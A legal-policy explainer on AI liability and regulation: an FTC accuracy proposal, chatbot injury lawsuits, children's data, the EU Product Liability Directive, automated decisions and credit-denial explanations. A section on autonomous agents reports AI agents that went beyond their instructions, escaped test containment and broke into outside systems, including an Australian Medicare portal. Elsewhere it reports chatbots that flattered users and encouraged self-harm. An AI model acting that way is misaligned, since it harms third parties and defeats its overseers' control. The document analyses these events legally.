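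5. If a state law forces a company to deceive consumers in this way, it conflicts with the FTC Act, and the federal law prevails.

For the first step, the FTC quotes marketing phrases such as xAI's "truth-seeking AI companion". For the second, it cites a figure that more than 90 percent of users do not fact-check AI answers. To illustrate hidden steering, it describes a hypothetical company that trains a model to alter facts in order to correct what its developers see as "historical injustices".

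A company does not violate the Act merely because imperfect technology leads its chatbot to invent a court case, but it may do so by understating how often such errors happen.

A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its aims. The notice must be prominent enough to change what users expect, so a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the theory could also reach companies that fine-tune someone else's model. These would include the wearable's maker if it adjusted a licensed model for its own purposes.

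The FTC's main example of a state law is Colorado's AI Act, revised in May 2026 and effective in January 2027. The agency is concerned that a developer worried about liability for discrimination might quietly adjust a hiring or lending model to make its results look more even across groups, while still advertising it as accurate.

### Objections to the statement

Several objections concern the first two steps. Sayyed, who supports much of the proposal, argues that "Meet your thinking partner" is puffery, not a promise about how a company trains its model. When an advertisement's meaning is not clear on its face, the FTC normally needs surveys or similar evidence of how consumers understand it, and the agency offers none here. The fact-checking figure shows that people rely on AI answers, but not that they expect developers to pursue accuracy above everything else. Most people probably assume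 that a chatbot also tries to be polite, legal and safe.

The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with 20 other attorneys general, disputes the idea that a model starts out neutral and a company then distorts it. Developers shape every model when they choose its training data and reward some answers over others, and the data itself has biases. An adjustment may make a model more accurate, for example by correcting data that covers one group of patients far better than another. The FTC could reply that it objects to secrecy, whatever the model's starting point. That reply works for questions with checkable answers, but a request for advice about a marriage has no single accurate answer.

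The proposal also treats hidden aims unevenly. Sayyed notes that its examples of wrongful steering all concern left-leaning aims, while a footnote exempts refusals made for cybersecurity. Refusing to answer a question for safety reasons also frustrates the user's aim. If hidden steering is deceptive, the rule should apply to every hidden aim that consumers would care about, including commercial ones such as the My Friend Cayla doll's scripted love of Disney films. A rule that punished only one political direction would invite a First Amendment challenge, though the FTC would answer that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial claims.

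*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (EPIC, 2026) focuses on state law. EPIC argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination, so a model adjusted to comply with those laws does not mislead anyone. It adds that a biased system may itself be an unfair practice, since a rejected tenant or job applicant suffers real injury and cannot choose which software screens them. The FTC relied on similar reasoning when it banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security.

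EPIC goes too far when it says that complying with a state law cannot violate the FTC Act. If a developer advertised that its hiring model ignored age, then added an age adjustment to satisfy a state law, the advertisement would be false whatever the reason for the change. The FTC is right about that. But the developer could obey both laws by correcting the advertisement, so the state law would not force it to deceive anyone.

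This is the strongest argument against the fifth step, and Sayyed makes it too. Federal law can override a state law when nobody can comply with both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress intended. The FTC accepts that clear disclosure prevents deception, so the first kind of conflict is unlikely. The FTC could still argue that state laws encourage hidden changes that are difficult to explain to users, but that would only show that disclosure is inconvenient. The FTC Act does not expressly override state law, and courts would decide the question.

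The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the Rytr reversal, in which the FTC refused to act on a harm that might happen. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the agency has described a kind of deception without identifying a false advertisement or a deceived consumer. Sayyed adds that the FTC's main evidence that companies distort facts in training is a single news report of an employee's remarks. The FTC could use its power to order reports from AI companies to find out whether they do this.

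The comment period closed on 31 July 2026. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal with no effective date, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted it since. Even a final version would not be binding, and the FTC would have to prove deception in each case.

Companies may still change their behaviour because of the FTC's proposal. NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses, wants the FTC to distinguish the laboratory that trains a model from the firm that builds a customer service assistant on it, because the proposal refers only to "AI companies". A developer that adjusts a model to comply with Colorado's law can reduce its risk by disclosing the change where customers will see it. Arnold & Porter doubts whether a general notice that outputs comply with anti-discrimination law would be enough, and the FTC has not given an example of a sufficient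 notice.

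## Answering for harm done by chatbots and agents

The wearable assistant can mislead its owner whenever it answers a question, and some wrong answers cost people money or injure them. Claimants and regulators have had to address these harms with older laws on careless statements, consumer protection, professional licences, children's privacy and defective products.

### Wrong answers

In 2022 Jake Moffatt, travelling after a grandmother's death, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy didn't allow refunds after travel. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. That claim requires a careless false statement by someone who owes the listener a duty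 of care, and a loss caused by the listener's reasonable reliance on the statement.

Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should check one page of the site against another.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and the case was easy to decide because the airline's chatbot had misdescribed the airline's own policy. General assistants answer questions about things their makers know nothing about, and they come with warnings. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist, who did not believe it, that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025, partly because the warnings meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken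 the answer as fact. European regulators do not accept such warnings as a substitute for the accuracy the GDPR requires.

Warnings may count for less when the answer concerns someone's health. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a man's allegation that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. They argue that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

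State licensing boards can act before anyone is hurt, because the law forbids unlicensed people to present themselves as doctors even if no patient is harmed. Pennsylvania's medical board took action on 1 May 2026, alleging that a character on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented personas, had claimed to be a licensed doctor (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports a law firm's view that regulators generally accept AI that assists professionals but scrutinise products sold as replacements for them. A company can answer that a fictional doctor no more practises medicine than an actor does. That defence is reasonable when the user knows the doctor is fictional, but weak if the character insists that its licence is real.

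### Children's data

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires a parent's verifiable consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. It covers services aimed at children and general-audience services that actually know a user is under 13.

Amazon paid $25 million in 2023 to settle claims that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and failed to honour parents' deletion requests. The order also barred it from using deleted recordings to improve its products. Amended FTC rules, which companies had to follow by April 2026, require separate parental consent before a company passes a child's data to another firm for training AI. The rules also count voiceprints as personal information, which matters for voice assistants used at home.

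The "actual knowledge" condition gives a general service a reason not to ask how old its users are, and the Act does not protect teenagers. Only the FTC and state attorneys general can enforce it. Parents who want to sue must rely on other laws, as a mother and her two children did in a proposed class action against OpenAI on 13 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe that case in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* as one of 13 complaints against the company in two days.

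### Whether a chatbot is a product

Most of the serious cases concern companion chatbots, which imitate a friend, partner or fictional character. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months in intimate conversations with its chatbots. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had recently rehired them.

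Garcia relied partly on product liability, under which a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product. A design can be defective if it is more dangerous than ordinary users would expect, or if a safer design was available at reasonable cost. Product liability suits chatbot cases better than negligent misrepresentation does, because plaintiffs seldom complain that one particular statement was false. But it traditionally covers physical goods, and courts have refused to treat the ideas in books, songs and games as defective products.

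Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words as speech that users had a right to receive. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to dismiss the case. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed.

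That line is workable for age checks but much harder to draw for a chatbot's warmth, its memory of past conversations or its habit of agreeing with the user, because these design choices reach people only through words. Companies can point out that novelists also choose words to keep readers absorbed. Unlike a novelist, though, a chatbot can adjust each sentence to one distressed person, and a court could regulate that feature without judging any idea.

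No appeals court reviewed the ruling. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families from other states, including Colorado, Texas and New York. According to Fortune (2026), the companies did not disclose the terms or admit liability.

### The cases against OpenAI

OpenAI now faces the same arguments over ChatGPT. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued the company in San Francisco. OpenAI replied that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Similar suits followed, and in February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases under one judge. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and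 endorsed suicidal thoughts.

Plaintiffs will have difficulty proving causation. Courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and a death, and many users in crisis were ill before they opened the app. In some cases, plaintiffs' lawyers can counter these points. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several families, says that 15-year-old Mathias Habib had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. That is one side's account, and OpenAI can contest it at trial.

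Other suits concern attacks by ChatGPT users. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI could have prevented a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge by alerting the police to the attacker's chats.

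American courts have required therapists to protect people whom a patient threatens, but therapists usually see one patient at a time. Extending that duty to chatbot companies would push them to read and report far more private conversations, and some of those reports would be wrong. A narrower duty, covering only conversations that company staff had already reviewed and found alarming, would mostly avoid this.

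### What the companies changed

On 11 September 2025 the FTC used section 6(b) to order seven companies to explain how they run companion chatbots. The orders went to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how each company makes money from engagement, approves characters, tests for harm to children, enforces age limits and uses what people say in conversations. The FTC decides whether to publish the answers.

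The companies added most of their safeguards within weeks or months of a lawsuit or an official inquiry.

| Company | When | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | October 2024, as Garcia sued | Pop-up directing users who mention self-harm to a crisis line |
| Character.AI | December 2024 | Separate model for teenagers, and a notice after an hour's use |
| Character.AI | March 2025 | Activity reports for parents |
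| Character.AI | November 2025 | No open-ended chat for under-18s, with new age checks |
| OpenAI | September 2025, a month after the Raine suit | Parental controls, with alerts when a teenager seems in acute distress |
| OpenAI | January 2026 | Software that estimates whether a user is under 18 |
| Meta | January 2026 | Pause on teenagers' access to its AI characters |

OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many of the complaints, from ChatGPT in February 2026, though it gave low use as the reason.

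Timing alone doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused these changes, and press coverage and proposed legislation also added pressure. Character.AI mentioned questions from regulators when it announced the end of open-ended chat for minors. That change, which no court had ordered, was the most drastic in the table because it removed the product's main feature for a whole age group.

Those announcements do not stop a company from reversing them, and they do not protect a child whom the age check mistakes for an adult. California and New York have since passed statutes specifically on companion chatbots, while Italy fined the maker of Replika under privacy law.

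### State lawsuits

State attorneys general prefer consumer law to product liability for reasons given in Morgan Lewis' *AI Enforcement Accelerates as Federal Policy Stalls and States Step In* (2026). Consumer statutes often allow a penalty for each violation and do not require proof that any individual suffered damage, so a state can avoid arguing over what caused a particular death. Defendants also find it hard to move such cases to federal court.

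Kentucky was the first state to sue Character.AI, on 8 January 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight used the same lawyers but filed separately, so nine state courts will consider much the same claims. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded promises of safety, for example by rating its app suitable for children of 12 or 13. The states also accuse the company of training its models to flatter users and imitate emotion to keep them talking, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

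The safety claims are the easiest to prove, because a court can compare an advertisement with a company's records, as the FTC did with Workado's claim of 98 percent accuracy. An age rating is a specific statement, while "trustworthy and reliable", another phrase the states attack, is closer to puffery.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Its troubles also included an expensive product and the earlier loss of its founders to Google. Stenlund (2026), in *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, reports that Disney had hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees before the filing.

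Two days later a coalition of attorneys general told the court what conditions they wanted any buyer to meet. These included age checks that do not rely on a birthdate the user types in, removal of characters posing as doctors, therapists or lawyers, limits on training models with users' chats, and a chance for everyone to delete their data before a sale. The attorneys general had been negotiating similar terms with the company but had not reached an agreement.

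The judge let the sale process go ahead. A buyer called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition has since bid more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), under-18s' accounts will not transfer, but adults' chat histories will. The court is due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December.

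The company can keep its promise on minors only if it knows which users are minors. The states believe that it misclassified many children as adults between 2022 and 2025, when it did not check ages adequately. Those children's conversations would pass to the buyer with the rest. Bankruptcy law can require an independent ombudsman to review a sale of personal data, but Bot Mutiny points out that this safeguard applies only when a company has promised customers not to transfer their data. Character.AI's privacy policy made no such promise.

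*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" as far as the law allows. If the court approves those terms, the chatbots will continue under a new owner, and people injured before the sale will generally have to claim against what is left of the old company, alongside its other creditors. Kentucky can continue its case because bankruptcy does not stop a state from enforcing its consumer laws, but it would have to join the other creditors to collect a penalty.

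### Lawsuits as oversight

A lawsuit can bring out records that a company would never publish. Once a case passes the first motions, each side can demand the other's emails, test results and internal data, and question its staff under oath. Kentucky made evidence of this kind public in October 2026, when it lifted redactions from its complaint. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, describes 2025 conversations in which chatbots urged users to starve or injure themselves, and a March 2025 email in which a user reported a chatbot's abusive replies to the company's help centre. The email matters most because it suggests that the company had notice. Kentucky's complaint also cites company records showing 2.1 million US accounts with a declared age under 18, about a tenth of the total.

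Most of this evidence stays confidential unless a judge or a party releases it, and cases usually settle before trial. Garcia's case produced an important ruling and probably hastened real changes, but the public still doesn't know what Character.AI's engineers understood about the risk in 2024. State cases are better in this respect because attorneys general answer to voters and normally publish their settlements.

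Lawsuits also come late. Garcia could sue only after her son had died, and the first safeguard in the table followed her complaint. A regulator with the power to test the product in 2023 might have asked for an age check then. One advantage of lawsuits is that people can bring them without waiting for the government to act.

### Agents that act by themselves

An agent can do harm directly, by spending money, deleting files or entering somebody else's computer.

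Under electronic transactions laws in nearly every US state, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. If an AI wearable orders twelve concert tickets instead of two, the seller can probably hold the owner to the purchase, and the owner would have to seek the money from the maker. The FTC has long treated charges without informed consent as an unfair practice. In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million to parents whose children had bought things inside apps without permission. An agent that buys without asking could face the same complaint, so the maker should have it confirm each purchase.

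Unauthorised access by agents is a harder case. During 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had gone beyond their instructions, reached the internet and broken into outside systems, sometimes during tests that should have kept them contained. One target was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

At a Reuters event on 25 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson argued that nobody would blame a tool for doing what someone told it to do, and that describing agents as if they were people helps companies escape liability. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson saw no need for new laws yet and stressed that "audit trails tell the real story". A company will therefore want a log of who set the agent's task, what permissions the agent had and which limits were in force.

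Comparing an agent to a tool works well when a company runs the agent itself. The comparison is less useful when a customer runs it, because the customer then gives the instructions, and Ferguson's FTC excused Rytr when its customers misused its software. It also fits badly when nobody told the agent to break in. A better comparison for those cases is a machine with a faulty guard, whose maker should have foreseen the accident.

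The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The investigation had begun in the summer. By 15 October the agency had issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (Washenko, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, 2026). It has not named every company involved or said which conduct it is examining.

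Section 5 may be awkward to apply because its unfairness test concerns injury to consumers, whereas the victims of an escaped agent are mostly other businesses. The FTC might do better with a deception claim if a company had told the public that its agents were securely contained. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September could also support such claims. President Trump called it "morally" binding, but a company that publicly promises particular controls and then omits them may have deceived its customers. Iowa has tried another approach. Its consumer suit against OpenAI includes a separate count on the company's testing of autonomous agents.

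### The Medicare portal in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. In November 2026, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

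Existing Australian law covers such a breach poorly. The federal Criminal Code punishes unauthorised access to restricted data, but only if the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Paul Ohm described the same gap to the US Senate. Prosecutors can attribute a state of mind to a company whose culture tolerated the offence, but such a culture would be hard to show for a test that went wrong. Since June 2025, people have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, but only if the invasion was intentional or reckless.

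The Privacy Act requires organisations to report serious data breaches, but the duty falls mainly on whoever holds the data. A portal's operator cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. The company whose agent entered the portal may know first, but it may have no clear duty to tell anyone unless the agent brought back personal information. A rule requiring AI companies to notify the owner of any system their agents enter without permission would close that gap.

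### The EU's new liability rules

The EU has done more than any US state to settle whether software is a product. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in 2025.

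A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, cybersecurity and the product's ability to learn after sale. The manufacturer and the maker of any defective component are liable without proof of carelessness. A component can include a cloud service that the product needs in order to work. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also pursue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, a warehouse company that handled the product may be liable, and in some cases a retailer or online marketplace.

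Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data they did not use for work. If an escaped agent corrupted a company's servers, the company could not claim under the directive.

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in several ways.

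- **Disclosure:** Once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- **Presumed defect:** The court presumes a defect if the company withholds that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- **Technical complexity:** If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

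The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose Giulia in Milan buys the wearable in March 2027. In May the maker updates its cloud model. In June she asks the device to read a medicine label, and it tells her to take two tablets when the label says one. She faints, breaks her glasses and spends two nights in hospital.

| Loss | Amount | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and lost earnings | €5,000 | Yes |
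| Pain and suffering | €4,000 | Yes, as far as Italian law compensates it |
| Glasses | €300 | Yes, although the 1985 directive excluded property losses this small |
| Price of the wearable | €250 | No, because the defective product itself does not count |

Giulia can claim €9,300. If the court finds her partly at fault for not reading the label herself and reduces the award by a fifth, she receives €7,440.

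She can sue the US maker, or its Dublin business if that is the importer. Her app's record of the conversation, a photograph of the box and the hospital's notes should make the claim plausible, so the court could order the maker to produce its label-reading tests from before and after the May update. If the maker refuses, the court will presume that the device was defective. The maker cannot argue that the device was safe when she bought it, because the maker controlled the update. A term excluding liability for medical use would not protect the maker, though a prominent warning might lower the level of safety that users are entitled to expect.

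The maker's best argument is that the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not liable under the old directive for printing a harmful health tip, and the new directive's preamble keeps the distinction between information and products. Giulia can reply that the wearable misread an image, which is a malfunction. A case against a companion chatbot that talked a user into despair would be much harder to win, and European courts may adopt Judge Conway's distinction between an app's design and the ideas it expresses.

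The directive also depends on national legislation, which every member state must have in place by 9 December 2026. If Italy were late, Giulia could not enforce the directive against a private company. Italian judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might have a claim against the state for the delay. Some countries have been very late before, including France, which put the 1985 directive into national law in 1998, ten years after the deadline.

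## Making automated decisions about people

The maker of the wearable assistant uses a second model to decide which buyers may pay in instalments, and a buyer it rejects may never learn why. Landlords use similar software to screen tenants, employers to rank job applicants, and ride-hailing platforms to close drivers' accounts. European law restricts these automated decisions. US law mostly permits them, but it requires lenders to explain why they refused credit and gives people rights over the reports that outside companies sell about them.

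### Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them just as seriously. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human involvement as examples. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on contract or consent must also let the person reach a human, give their view and contest the decision.

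Lenders often buy credit scores from other companies, which raises the question of who makes the decision. In one case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked what data SCHUFA held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that its customers made the decisions.

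In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the duty to explain the score would fall on the lender, which could not explain it, rather than on the credit agency, which could. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, so the agency must meet one of the three exceptions.

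The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the ruling rests on that finding, so lenders and credit agencies have a reason to describe the score as one factor among many. A regulator can test that description against the lender's records. If a bank refused 98 of the last 100 applicants below a certain score, the description is wrong, because the score is determining the outcome.

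Companies can also argue that a person was involved in the decision. Uber argued this in Amsterdam after it closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, but in April 2023 an appeals court found that its staff had played little more than a symbolic part in the decisions. The EU has since adopted a directive that requires a human to decide whether to suspend or dismiss a platform worker, and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

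The wearable's maker wants to approve buyers at the checkout in seconds, so the contract exception is the obvious one for it to use. The maker would have to show that automation is necessary, which is difficult if a clerk could approve buyers by the next morning. The Digital Omnibus, as the Commission proposed it, would allow automated decisions under a contract even where a human could have made them.

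### What counts as an explanation

The leading case on explaining automated decisions began when an Austrian operator refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her information that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explained too little. The agency added nothing, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done enough.

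In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a customer had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be short and intelligible, however complex the model. Neither the formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

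For a refused loan, such an explanation might be "we would have approved you if your monthly debt payments had been $600 instead of $900". That is easy to understand and act on. But any one of several changes would usually have reversed the refusal, and the company chooses which to mention. It can mention the debt and leave out the applicant's postcode, which may have mattered just as much.

Both SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

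This is a sensible compromise, though it leaves the applicant dependent on officials. An expert in the Austrian case had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the customer's value for each factor, and a year of other people's scores so that the customer could check the explanation. Under the judgment, she might see very little of that, even if a regulator or court sees all of it. The judgment came more than five years after the Austrian ruling and sent the case back to Vienna, and few people will pursue a dispute over €10 a month for that long.

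The pressure has had some effect. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a simpler score based on twelve criteria, with points that consumers can add up themselves.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision, generally within 30 days of a complete application. A lender that refuses must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The duty may not apply to plans with no finance charge and no more than four instalments, such as some "pay in four" offers.

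Under Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, a lender may not explain a refusal only by saying that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. Telling applicants that their score was too low just repeats the refusal, and doesn't help them find a mistake in the data, improve their next application or suspect discrimination. The lender must name the factors it actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

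Suppose Daniel applies to pay for a $400 wearable over twelve months, with interest. The maker's model awards points on four factors and approves anyone with 62 or more. Daniel gets 42. Under the commentary, the maker can identify its main reasons for denying him by comparing his points on each factor with those of applicants who only just passed, or with those of all applicants.

| Factor | Daniel | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
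|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 14 | 20 | 6 | 25 | 11 |
| Debt compared with income | 10 | 18 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Length of credit history | 8 | 12 | 4 | 18 | 10 |
| Recent credit applications | 10 | 13 | 3 | 15 | 5 |

If the notice gives two reasons, the first method produces debt and payment history, while the second produces payment history and length of credit history. Both notices would be lawful and, in a sense, true, but Daniel would conclude from the first that he should pay down his debts and from the second that he mostly has to wait.

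### When the model does not add up points

Daniel's scorecard gives each factor a definite number of points, but in many machine-learning models, the effect of one input depends on the others. A model might give 70 points to someone with either high debt or a short credit history, but only 50 to someone with both. Daniel has both, so he would pass if he fixed either one.

Which factor counts as the reason depends on the order in which they are added. If we start from a good applicant and add the debt first, the debt doesn't change the score and the short history lowers it by 20 points. If we add the short history first, the debt accounts for the whole drop. The Shapley value, a widely used technique, averages over the possible orders and attributes 10 points to each factor. That is a fair way to divide the blame, but it is a convention, and it hides that neither factor would have mattered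 alone.

Real models are much harder to explain. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations to compare, so the software estimates the answer from a sample. To do this, it often makes up applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with fifteen years of credit history. Inputs also overlap. If a model uses both late rent and low bank balances, the technique may split one underlying problem into two small reasons, and an unrelated factor may then rank first.

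Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation techniques in 2022 and found that they often gave different answers about which inputs mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed had no agreed way to choose between the techniques. A lender could, in good faith or not, adopt the one that produces the reasons that reflect least badly on it.

The federal consumer finance bureau warned in 2023 guidance that "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason to give if a lender had cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases. If a lender let a language model judge applications and write the notices, the stated reasons might be specific but unrelated to the decision.

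The best remedy is probably a simpler model, if it predicts defaults nearly as well. Otherwise, the lender can check each notice by correcting the factor it lists and rerunning the application. If the score hardly changes, the stated reason is wrong.

### Credit reports, tenants and job applicants

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers reports on people that an outside company compiles and others use to make decisions about credit, insurance, housing or jobs. The reporting company must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" and must generally investigate a disputed entry within 30 days. An employer must send an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it.

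Anyone who refuses a person because of a report must name the company that supplied it and say that this company did not make the decision. The person then has 60 days to ask for a free copy and can dispute errors, according to Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice* (2026).

A borrower's rights depend on where the lender got the data. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history. If the lender bought it from a reporting company, the notice to the borrower must name that company. If a former landlord supplied it directly, the borrower has a weaker right to ask what kind of information it was.

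The Act also lets people correct data but not the conclusions a model draws from it. In Massachusetts, a landlord's agent turned down Mary Louis after the screening company SafeRent gave her a low score, and told her she could not appeal. She argued that the score ignored her housing voucher, which would have paid much of her rent. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million, without admitting fault, and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless independent experts validated the score. Her case relied on housing discrimination law because her complaint was mainly about what the score left out.

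Job applicants are trying to extend the 1970 Act to hiring software. In January 2026 two of them sued Eightfold AI, which rates candidates for employers, arguing that its ratings are consumer reports. If they win, applicants could see their ratings and dispute the underlying data before an employer rejects them. Eightfold denies wrongdoing. Its best argument is that it merely processes an employer's own applications, much as AI note-taking companies argue that their products are only their customers' tape recorders.

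### The Earnest settlement

On 10 July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denied the allegations. The office's settlement document, *In the matter of Earnest Operations LLC*, gives an unusually clear account of how a lender can send people the wrong reasons for its decisions.

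Earnest's employees chose the reasons for refusing an applicant from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out educational factors that the company's models used, such as an applicant's degree type or the rank of their college, so employees picked another reason when the true one was missing. Earnest later had a model generate the reasons. When it failed to produce a specific one, as it sometimes did, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant without being able to see what had caused the refusal.

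Until September 2017 one of Earnest's models also used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. An accurate notice could have exposed the problem, because a borrower who learned that other graduates' defaults had counted against her would have had a reason to complain.

The settlement puts Earnest under closer oversight than most AI developers face. It bars the company from using that default rate or college rank. Earnest must adopt methods to ensure that its lending models are interpretable and that it can validate each reason on every notice. It must also test its models each year for discrimination, keep records of each decision for four years, and send the state an initial compliance report and then annual reports for three years. Massachusetts can also demand the raw data.

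Massachusetts brought the case under its own consumer protection law, treating breaches of the federal credit act as unfair and deceptive practices. Other states with similar laws could try the same approach, which has become more important as federal agencies withdraw.

### The federal retreat

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used to enforce the duty to give reasons. In November 2023 it ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million for discriminating against credit card applicants whom staff took to be Armenian American, and for hiding this behind false reasons, which people rather than software had invented. Asurity's *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices* (2023) drew lenders' attention to the finding about false reasons.

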